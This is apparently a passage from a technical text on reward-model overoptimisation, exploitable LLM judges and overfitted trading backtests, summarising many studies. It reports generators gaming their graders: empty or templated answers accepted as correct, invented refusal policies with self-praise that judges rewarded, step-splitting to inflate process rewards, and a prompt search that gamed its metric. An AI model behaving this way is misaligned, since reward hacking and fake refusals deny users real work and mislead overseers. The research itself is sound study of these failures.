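The horizontal axis of the best-of-n curve is uncertain because the KL formula gives only an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues' guarantee that this bound is close to the true value applies only when $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. At $n=60{,}000$, every answer would need a probability far below 1 in 3.6 billion, and a short answer such as "A sponge" is probably more likely than that. For prompts with short answers, the formula may therefore overstate how far the generator had moved from its starting distribution.

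Selection on simple random error, as in the shrinkage formula, can slow the rise of the gold score but cannot reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the $\beta$ term to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. When a reader questioned whether the two causes could be separated so neatly in an online discussion of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, one of the researchers replied that some of the random error can be separated cleanly but the rest is "a bit blurry".

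### What moves the peak

With the generator and the amount of data held constant, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size and only $\beta$ changed. Because $\beta$ appears in an exponent, even a small reduction has a large effect. Lowering it from 0.24 to 0.20 in the example above moves the peak from 20 to 55 nats and raises the gold score there from 1.08 to 1.48.

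More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them gained little. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. Validation loss, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.693, was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons.

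Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one based on a simple model of selection. Suppose that the qualities of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ different answers and carries no information about the rest, so choosing one of the rest gains nothing on average. The most anyone could gain is the expected maximum of the answers compared, which grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of their number. A separate argument shows that a generator that moves $K$ nats can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. If a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, then

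$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

This ceiling applies no matter how the developer trains the reward model. It also suggests that the distance the generator can usefully move grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling them justifies only about 0.7 nats more.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a line in $M$ accounted for 57.1%. A line in $\ln M$ accounted for 99.0%, a difference from the square root that was not statistically significant. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better when the labels contained no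 noise.

Returns diminish steeply under either form. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. The experiment used no human raters and trained no generator, so it supports the law for selecting among answers but does not show whether the law holds for full reinforcement learning.

The reward model can also be retrained on new comparisons of the optimised generator's outputs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), again using a gold model, found that overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds, though the improvements levelled off.

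Gao and colleagues compared generators of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The larger generator started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger generator did not exploit the proxy more. The experiment tested only two sizes, so it could easily have missed a trend.

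### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

In the example table, at a divergence of 16 nats, best-of-n is no better than the starting generator, but reinforcement learning is close to its peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to overoptimise them. A limit of 10 nats could therefore be too loose for best-of-n and needlessly tight for reinforcement learning.

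KL divergence counts every change in the generator's probabilities, whether or not the change affects quality. Switching from "do not" to "don't" everywhere increases the KL divergence but makes the generator's answers no better or worse. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. Best-of-n changes the generator's outputs only by selecting for score, whereas reinforcement learning can accumulate changes that don't improve the score.

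*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* explains that it used KL divergence mostly because earlier work did. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when the paper plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but it later reached a higher gold score.

Even with the same training method, a KL divergence that is safe for one generator may be unsafe for another from the same family. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with a bonus for varied output instead of a penalty for moving away from the starting generator. The models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without collapsing immediately, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimised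 at similar KL divergences.

### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods train the generator directly on the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model, making each preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. A coefficient controls how strongly training holds the generator near its starting point. The lack of a separate proxy to exploit does not necessarily make these methods immune to overoptimisation.

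Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which do not train a separate reward model. The team trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, each with seven settings of the coefficient that limits how far a model moves from its starting point. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the starting model increased, win rates rose and then fell. With the weakest constraint, the models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data.

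The reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The results are good evidence that win rates peak, but weak evidence for either formula. *RePO* (2025) found a similar peak in another method of this type, which filters its training pairs. Moderate filtering improved the model and heavy filtering made it worse.

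Model size mattered more here than in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. The smallest Pythia model showed signs of overoptimisation almost at once, while the largest was less prone to it. The two findings may be compatible because the network trained in DPO also serves as an implicit reward model. Using a larger network therefore also means using a larger reward model, and larger reward models are harder to exploit.

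### A test with current models

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied reward models that output their judgements as text. Given two stories, some of these models named the better one immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The gold model, which had 32 billion parameters, was trained to predict which of two Reddit stories received more votes, and it picked the story with more votes in 79% of held-out pairs. Smaller reward models were trained on the gold model's labels, and generators were then trained on the smaller models' judgements of pairs of newly written stories.

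On stories written by people, the reasoning models agreed with the gold model more often than the immediate-answer models did at every size. But when used in training, the immediate-answer models produced generators with a higher peak gold rating than the reasoning models did in seven of eight matched settings.

The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a generator with a 100-point lead normally wins about 64% of comparisons. After peaking, generators trained on immediate answers lost 60 points on average, and those trained on reasoned verdicts lost 130. In one run with a reasoning model, the generator's rating fell from 803 to 501, below the 542 reached with a reward model that had no special training.

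Extra training could make a reward model more accurate but less useful. A reasoning reward model that agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of pairs trained a better generator than a later version that agreed on 82.3%. Rafailov and colleagues had similarly found that, with DPO, accuracy on the recorded comparisons was almost unrelated to summary quality.

Reasoning itself may not explain the difference, because the researchers trained the two kinds of reward model by different methods. The gold model, like the immediate-answer models, answered without reasoning, so part of their advantage may come from sharing its preferences.

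The larger generators in this experiment peaked earlier. With a reasoning reward model of 4 billion parameters, the two smallest generators peaked near the end of training, at about 460 steps. The 4-billion generator peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion one around step 130. This differs from what Gao and colleagues found, but they located the peak by KL divergence rather than by training step, so both findings could be true if larger generators move further in each step. A developer who switches to a larger generator cannot assume that the old number of training steps is still safe.

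### How well a model can stand in for people

A gold model also has flaws. In the riddle example, choosing from 30,000 answers produced one about potholes that damage passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave "A sponge". The pothole answer was therefore better by the experiment's definition, even though "A sponge" is the accepted answer to the riddle.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that they measured the loss from optimising a proxy of the labels, but not the further loss when the labels differ from what people want. Human labels can also differ in this way, because labellers may choose an answer that only appears to do what they intended. The proxies and the gold model also came from the same GPT-3 family. As with the molecule classifiers, errors they shared could raise both scores, and the gold curve would not show the harm.

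People are also less consistent than a gold model that always labels a given pair the same way. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated human feedback with language models. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. But it gave qualitatively different results for overoptimisation because its labels varied too little. Using 13 simulated annotators and randomly reversing a quarter of the labels reproduced the overoptimisation seen with human feedback.

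The story-writing experiment shows that a gold rating can miss repetition across stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated generator trained on immediate answers began with the same line. A reader of several stories would notice this at once, but a model that compares only two stories at a time is unlikely to penalise it. Raychev and colleagues also used a different language model to compare the best generators from the two kinds of reward model. It preferred those trained on immediate answers in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking.

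True quality also rose and then fell in the summarisation experiment, where human labellers judged the summaries, so the pattern does not depend on simulated labels. The formulas and the effects of model size and data have weaker support, because the evidence for them comes from experiments that used a model's labels in place of human ones.

### A frozen reward model that often held up

Long optimisation against a fixed reward model does not always end in collapse. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested a method that checks each new experience before an agent learns from it. To measure the check's contribution, they also ran a version without it, in which the agent trained on the predictions of a frozen reward model.

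The researchers used four small grid worlds and three simulated robots, each with a planted flaw that rewarded the wrong behaviour. They trained the reward model on early data in which the agent had not exploited the flaw, then froze it. In five of the seven tasks, agents trained on the frozen model's predictions did as well as agents trained on the true reward. The model had never learned to reward the flaw, so agents gained no reward from exploiting it.

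The method failed in the two tasks where the agent later met situations that the early data had not covered. In one, the shortest route crosses a forbidden square, and the agent is penalised for crossing only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor was always there in the early data but was absent half the time afterwards. Nine of ten runs ended below the worst run trained on the true reward. In the other task, stepping into a bucket makes every tomato plant look watered. The observed reward rose well above what real watering could earn, while the agent did less real watering.

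A good average result could hide a failed run. In one of the ten runs on the four-legged robot task, the policy severely exploited errors in the frozen reward model. The predicted reward rose far above what the robot could achieve, and its true performance collapsed. The effect on the ten-run average was too small to be statistically significant.

These were small networks that learned numerical rewards in simple simulations, so five successes in seven tasks don't indicate how often a reward model for language would stay reliable when optimised.

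## Language models used as judges

A reward model needs thousands of comparisons before its scores are useful, whereas a judge needs only a prompt, which can be edited in a few minutes to change the criteria. Judges can also handle answers that a rule-based checker misjudges, such as a correct formula in an unexpected form. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that GPT-4o was right 94% of the time on VerifyBench, a benchmark of human-checked verdicts, while a rule-based checker was right 67% of the time.

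Some judges grade an output with a yes or no, which the training program converts to 1 or 0. Others give a mark out of ten, or decide which items on a weighted list of criteria (a rubric) the output satisfies. The program can also use the probability the judge assigns to the word "Yes", which distinguishes a confident verdict from a doubtful one.

Unlike a reward model, a judge grades by continuing a text that includes the generator's output. That output can therefore contain instructions or claims that change the grade, or leave a gap that the judge fills in. Language models also tend to agree with whatever they are asked to confirm. Generators have exploited each of these vulnerabilities, as well as the bias towards surface features that judges share with reward models.

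### Surface cues

Zhao and colleagues found their judge's weakness when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given each question, the generator's response and the correct reference answer, and output yes or no. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. When the researchers read the responses, they found only generic openings that introduced a solution without giving one, yet the judge had consistently marked them correct. The paper describes the collapse by response length and KL divergence, not accuracy.

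To find out how common the flaw was, the team gave many judges the same ten responses on five sets of questions. None of the responses contained an answer, so every acceptance was an error. Four were a punctuation mark or a blank space, and six were opening words in various languages.

| Judge | Average acceptance rate | Highest rate for one response on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
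| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned to grade | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last row shows results for a repaired judge. The researchers generated 20,000 new answers, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments wrong, and fine-tuned a judge on them together with 160,000 ordinary graded answers. It agreed with human graders about as well as before. The row above shows that training on the ordinary graded answers alone had already removed most of the problem, and adding the fragments removed most of what was left. However, these tests used fixed responses, and a generator in training can search for others. GPT-4o also sometimes accepted phrases close in meaning to the original openings.

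Other remedies were less dependable. Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had good accuracy and few false acceptances, while those with 32 and 72 billion had more. Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion model's average false acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

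With the question removed from the prompt, the judge saw only the response and the reference answer, and the larger model's rate of false acceptances on grade-school maths fell from 87.6% to zero. This may be because the judge had been solving the problem itself and comparing its own solution with the reference. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions, where a judge often needs the question to make sense of the answer.

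### Agreement bias

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. The same model, with its current parameters, was also the judge, so the judge changed during training. It was given the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and was prompted to judge whether the solution's answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes".

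Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, close to the result of training on the true answers. Rentschler and Roberts then continued training far beyond that point, and accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. They could measure the drop because GSM8K includes correct answers, which they had withheld from the judge. The solutions had become formulaic, with the final answer repeated many times and unsupported claims that no other answer was logical. They attribute the high rewards to acquiescence bias, survey researchers' term for the tendency to agree with any suggestion in a question.

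Accuracy also peaked and declined with two frozen judges from other model families, so the changing judge was probably not the cause. Averaging the scores of four judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

Giving the judge a few known answers worked much better. For 10% of the training problems, the researchers put the correct answer in the judge's prompt, and accuracy stayed stable. With only 1%, accuracy fell slightly. The generator's prompt was the same whether or not the judge had the answer, so the generator could not limit its persuasive wrong answers to the problems where the judge lacked it.

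The form of the reward may help explain why 1% was enough. Suppose that on an ordinary problem the judge gives one solution a 98% chance of being correct and another 95%. Their rewards differ by $\ln(0.98/0.95)$, or about 0.03. On a problem with a known answer, the judge might give a right solution 95% and a wrong one 0.01%, a difference of about 9.2, roughly 300 times as much. Rentschler and Roberts subtracted the group's mean reward but did not divide by its standard deviation. Dividing, as standard GRPO does, would have reduced the weight of these large differences in training.

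The evidence comes from one small model on problems with short numerical answers. The judge shared the generator's parameters, so training on the known answers could also have changed how it graded. A frozen judge might therefore need more known answers.

### When the judge does the work

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas. Each prompt was a research question drawn from an accepted machine-learning paper. The judge saw the question, the proposed idea and the paper's abstract, and gave a reward of 1 if the idea matched the paper's method and 0 if it didn't.

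The average reward stayed near zero for the first six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by epoch 11. When the researchers read the outputs that had earned full marks, they found unfilled templates, with an ellipsis and a placeholder phrase where the idea should have been. The judge wrote out its reasoning before its verdict, and it supplied the missing idea in that reasoning. Because its prompt included the abstract, the idea it supplied matched the abstract, and it gave the generator credit for the match.

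Salimi and colleagues fixed this by changing the judge. In the final version, two copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, break the abstract and the proposal into their technical parts and challenge each other's assessments. A third copy then gives the verdict. To test the judges, seven experts labelled 177 proposals. All the proposals that the final judge accepted were real matches, compared with 85% of those accepted by a simple one-prompt judge. But the final judge accepted only 30% of the real matches, while the simple one accepted 49%. The researchers chose this trade-off because a generator can learn to exploit a false acceptance, whereas a missed good idea does less harm.

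The perfect figure is based on few cases, since the reported rates imply that the final judge accepted only about 17 of the 177 proposals. Even if 15% of its acceptances were wrong in the long run, it would have about a one in sixteen chance of accepting 17 without an error.

Experts later rated ideas for 30 open research questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Ideas from the trained model averaged 3.43 for novelty, against 2.83 for the original model, and 3.38 for effectiveness, against 2.93. The trained model's ideas were slightly less feasible. It also chose the most novel of ten ideas for each question, so training may not account for the whole gain.

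### The arithmetic of the scoring rule

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used a process reward model, which checks each step of a solution as well as the final answer, to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 maths problems. Like a judge, the reward model wrote its verdicts as text, but the researchers had fine-tuned it for the task.

In the first version, the reward was the evaluator's final verdict. The generator learned to add a second, unrelated problem that it could solve, and the evaluator graded that problem and gave full marks. With two variants of the evaluator, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps. With a third, which gave only a final verdict, training looked normal until about step 400 and then collapsed. With all three variants, accuracy on separate competition problems fell to nearly zero.

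The researchers then rewarded an output only if it had exactly one answer section and one marked final answer, with nothing after it. With these rules, training with the best evaluator raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% from training on true answers. Without the rules, training with the same kind of evaluator had failed completely.

Adding credit for individual steps opened other routes. One rule gave an output with $n$ steps, $k$ of them marked correct, a reward of

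$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the final verdict is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a solution has 19 steps and the evaluator marks 3 of them wrong. Splitting the correct steps until there are 39 raises $k/n$ from 0.84 to 0.92 without fixing anything. The reward goes up by only 0.03, but when all the outputs in a group have the same final verdict, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns such small gaps into full-sized updates. The generator did learn to split its steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and took 39 for the same problem later, with simple additions spread over several lines.

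Another rule divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so ten correct steps earned 0.1 each, while a whole solution written as one step could earn 1. The generator therefore merged everything into a single step. Rahman and colleagues avoided both problems in their main method by rewarding only the final verdict.

### Which flaw a generator finds

Testing a judge in advance can reveal many flaws without showing which one a generator will exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicted this from how often the generator produces a pattern before training and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. The product of these two rates and the number of outputs per step is the pattern's "exposure", the number of rewards it would initially earn per step. With 256 outputs per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and is accepted 60% of the time earns about three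 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in only 0.2% but is accepted 90% of the time earns about one every two steps, so the generator should exploit the more common pattern first.

The researchers trained a small generator on maths problems in 36 runs, using seven judges. In 12 of the runs, the generator exploited a flaw. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

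All 12 runs used hard problems, which the original generator had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, which explains much of this. In a group of eight, an accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one the judge accepts, but about 0.5 if the judge accepts six. An empty response that the judge accepts therefore gets the strongest reinforcement when the generator produces no real solutions in that group.

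A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to whether generators would exploit it. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, graded answers more accurately than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), but generators exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one.

Only 19 of about 175,000 outputs from the original generator matched any of the 14 patterns, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it to produce them. Three runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which flaw comes to dominate when a generator can already exploit several, but not how often an ordinary run would find one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of evaluator errors, describes a related experiment with eight biases planted in judges. Generators exploited only six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps.

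### Stronger judges

Newer judges make fewer of the simplest mistakes. The most recent judge that Lyu and colleagues tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (released in 2026), accepted essentially only one of the 14 patterns. Open-ended tasks are a harder test because the judge has no reference answer to compare with.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge that applied the rubric. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

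The same difference appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The generator trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. The stronger judge made about one-seventh as many errors, but of the same kinds, such as giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or discussed the right topic without making the required claim.

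Training with a stronger judge did not make up for gaps in the rubric. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on 78.4% of prompts, strong judges comparing answers without the rubric preferred the original model to the one trained with the stronger judge. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, relevant and concise. Mahmoud and colleagues used the three newest models only to check the results, so the experiment does not show how well those models would perform as training judges.

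*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning makes judges safer. The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as a gold judge, trained smaller judges to imitate its grades, and trained generators on the smaller judges' scores. Judges that graded without reasoning first led to reward hacking at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones only delayed it. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the gold judge prevented it. When the judges had also learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, the generators' gold scores kept rising, and rose fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps.

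The researchers then read about 100 outputs from one of these generators, based on Llama 3.1 8B. In each one, the generator refused the request, cited an invented policy that forbade it, and added a note praising the refusal. The judges took the policy and the praise into account when grading, even though both were just part of the answer. Adding rules against this pattern to the gold judge's prompt did not solve the problem. The generator also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

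Agreement with the gold judge did not predict this difference. A 14-billion-parameter judge with a rubric agreed with the gold judge slightly more closely than an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet only the reasoning judge produced generators with high gold scores. Those scores were also misleading, because on their own they made the training look successful.

### Overfitting the judge's own prompt

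Developers often improve a judge by rewriting its prompt until its grades match human ones. This process also searches for a high score, and it can overfit. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, tuned a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. On the 15 code directories used for tuning, 12 of its ratings (80%) matched the human ones exactly. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt produced 28 ratings (51.9%) that matched the reference ratings. If those 28 include the original 12, the judge matched only 16 of the 39 new cases (41%).

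Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because the reference ratings also came from different sources. Senior engineers rated the 15 directories, but a model rated the other 39, after Wahi tuned it to match the engineers' ratings to within 0.3 points on average. Some of the mismatches could be that model's errors.

More careful instructions did not help. Over six rounds on the full set, the first prompt matched 25 ratings, and four revisions with tighter definitions, caps for known defects or extra checking steps matched between 23 and 25. The last revision left the rubric unchanged but made the judge write its explanation before its score instead of after, and it matched 28. The gain is only three cases, so it needs confirmation on other code.

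An automatic search over judge prompts can also exploit the program that measures agreement. In an early version of Wahi's system, the search replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, and the program silently recorded a 3 for each one. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because human ratings averaged closer to 3 than the judge's had. The system therefore selected the placeholder prompt. A person checking the results caught the mistake.

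The judge in *Debate as Reward* carries a similar risk. Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty prompting strategies and tested every change on the same 177 labelled proposals. Comparing so many versions made it more likely that one would make no false acceptances partly by luck. Testing the chosen judge on labelled proposals that were not used in the search would show how much of the improvement was real.

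## Backtests used as a training or search signal

A backtest scores a trading strategy by arithmetic, so confident wording cannot raise the score as it can when a judge model grades an essay. But the arithmetic relies on one stretch of past prices and on assumptions about how trades are executed, and a search can exploit both.

### From prices to a score

A backtest starts with a trading rule and a table of past prices, and works through the table day by day. On each day $t$ it takes four steps:

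1. It calculates a signal for every stock from the data available so far, such as the stock's gain over the past month.
2. It converts the signals into positions. Write $w_{i,t}$ for the share of the portfolio in stock $i$.
3. It charges for the trades that turn the previous day's positions into the new ones.
4. It applies the next day's price changes, $R_{i,t+1}$, to the new positions.

If trading costs a fraction $c$ of the amount traded, the portfolio's return is

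$$r_{t+1}=\sum_i w_{i,t}R_{i,t+1}-c\sum_i\left|w_{i,t}-w_{i,t-1}\right|.$$

At the end, the program calculates the Sharpe ratio of the daily returns and annualises it by multiplying by the square root of 252, the usual number of trading days in a year.

*Generating Synergistic Formulaic Alpha Collections via Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Xue and colleagues, 2023) used a simple rule of this kind for the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. Each day the program ranked the stocks by signal and aimed to hold the top 50 in equal amounts, but it replaced at most five a day to limit costs. Replacing five means selling a tenth of the portfolio and buying the same amount of other stocks. If each trade costs 0.1% of its value, this costs 0.02% of the portfolio a day, or about 5% a year.

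Forecasting skill raises the first sum in the formula because it puts the largest positions in the stocks that later rise. A generator without this skill can still raise the score by fitting chance patterns, using look-ahead, trading at unrealistically low costs or profiting from a general rise in the market.

### Chance patterns in one history

A Sharpe ratio measured over $T$ years has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt T$, because averaging over $T$ years divides the random variation in annual returns by $\sqrt T$. Over five years the standard error is 0.45. The best of 100 worthless, unrelated strategies will on average be 2.51 standard errors above zero, a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) describes a sales pitch that shows investors five years of simulated returns and a Sharpe ratio above 1. Someone could get that result by testing 100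 random strategies and showing only the best one.

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that fairly few trials can produce an impressive backtest, and notes that analysts rarely report how many they ran. *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) describes an online tool that uses random walks, which are unpredictable by construction, to demonstrate the problem. The tool tries every combination of a simple strategy's few whole-number settings on one random walk, then runs the best version on a second, where it does poorly in most runs.

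Combining signals can inflate a backtest even faster. Novy-Marx (2015), in *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals*, notes that researchers usually choose each signal's direction so that it made money in the backtest. Suppose ten independent signals are pure noise. About half lose money over five years, and the researcher trades those in reverse. Each signal then has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 0.36, which is 0.8 standard errors. An equal mix of the ten earns their average return with less than a third of the volatility, so its expected Sharpe ratio is $0.36\sqrt{10}$, or about 1.1, the same as for the best of 100 pure-noise strategies.

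### Look-ahead

Small errors in timing can make a worthless rule look profitable. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a rule that buys a stock for one day after a headline reports good results or a better outlook, and bets against it after bad news. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so the program trades on a 16:05 headline at that day's 16:00 closing price. With this error, the rule earned an average of 0.32% per trade on US stocks in 2026. When Wang used publication times and traded at the next opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade.

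The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. The faulty method showed a gain of 1.03% per trade on them, and the correct one a loss of 0.08%.

Such a leak raises returns only if the backtest also allows trading at the price from before the market reacted. Wang gave language-model agents the evening headlines early but filled their orders at the next morning's opening price, after the market had reacted, and their returns did not improve. A generator trained on a backtest with both errors would receive a higher reward for any rule that reacted to evening news.

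The choice of stocks can also introduce look-ahead. Wang's benchmark uses 56 companies that are large today. Equal holdings in all of them would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for an S&P 500 index fund, because the list leaves out companies that later shrank. A language model can also introduce future information if it has memorised price movements from the test period.

### Unrealistic costs

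Trading costs can turn a profitable strategy into a losing one. In *Alpha-R1*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to choose among 40 formulas for ranking stocks, then simulated portfolios of the ten highest-ranked stocks. With a fee of 0.1% and a five-day holding period, the portfolio of S&P 500 stocks returned 47.9% in 2025. The method lost money when the whole portfolio was replaced every day, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to trading costs.

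Large orders also move prices against the buyer, and a fixed fee doesn't account for this. Jiang and colleagues estimate that their strategy could manage about $30 million in S&P 500 stocks, but only on the order of a million dollars in the Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies. The highest simulated return, 80.5%, was in the Russell 2000, where investors could use the strategy least.

Chinese exchanges limit how far a stock's price can move in a day, and a stock that has reached its upper limit may have no sellers. The Alpha-R1 simulation rejects orders to buy stocks at that limit. If it filled them, training would favour buying stocks that had just jumped to the limit.

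### The market's general rise

A portfolio of stocks usually makes money when the market rises, whoever chose them. Analysts separate this effect from skill by fitting

$$r_t=\alpha+\beta m_t+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $r_t$ and $m_t$ are the returns of the portfolio and the market above the riskless rate, $\beta$ measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market, $\alpha$ is the average return left over, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. Subtracting the market's return from the reward removes the effect only if $\beta=1$. If the market gains 20% and a portfolio has a $\beta$ of 1.5, it beats the market by 10 percentage points with no skill at choosing stocks. Training during a rising market can therefore teach a generator to prefer volatile stocks, which will lose more when the market falls.

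Wang applied a version of this formula to 91 runs of six language models, with added terms for the returns associated with company size, growth and momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep winning). No run had an $\alpha$ that differed significantly from zero. In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return. When US stocks fell in 2022, all six models lost less than the market on average because they kept much of their money in cash.

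These models received general instructions and no training on trading results, so the study does not show whether such training could produce trading skill. A single result can easily mislead, because two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

### AlphaGen and its changing evaluator

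Yu and colleagues built AlphaGen, which searches for formulas that predict which stocks will do well. A neural network writes each formula one symbol at a time, up to a limit of 20. The symbols are prices, trading volume, constants and operations such as a 20-day maximum. They trained the network with PPO, which is also used to train language models.

The generator's reward comes from a downstream model, which is a weighted sum of the formulas in a pool. When the generator writes a new formula, the program adds it to the pool and refits all the weights to past returns. If the pool is then too large, the program drops the formula with the smallest weight. The reward is the accuracy of the refitted model, which Yu and colleagues measure by the information coefficient (IC). This is the daily correlation across stocks between the predictions and the returns over the next 20 days, averaged over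 all days.

The evaluator is only partly fixed. Its weights change after every new formula, but the prices from 2009 to 2018 and the chance patterns in them stay the same. The reward does not account for positions or trading costs.

Rewarding the combination worked much better than rewarding formulas one at a time. On CSI 300 stocks in 2020 and 2021, AlphaGen's average IC over ten runs was 0.073. The same kind of generator, rewarded for each formula's own IC, produced sets of formulas with an average IC of −0.017, slightly worse than guessing. Yu and colleagues report that this generator overfitted the training years and nearly stopped finding new formulas. Under the combined reward, the generator gains nothing by repeating a formula already in the pool.

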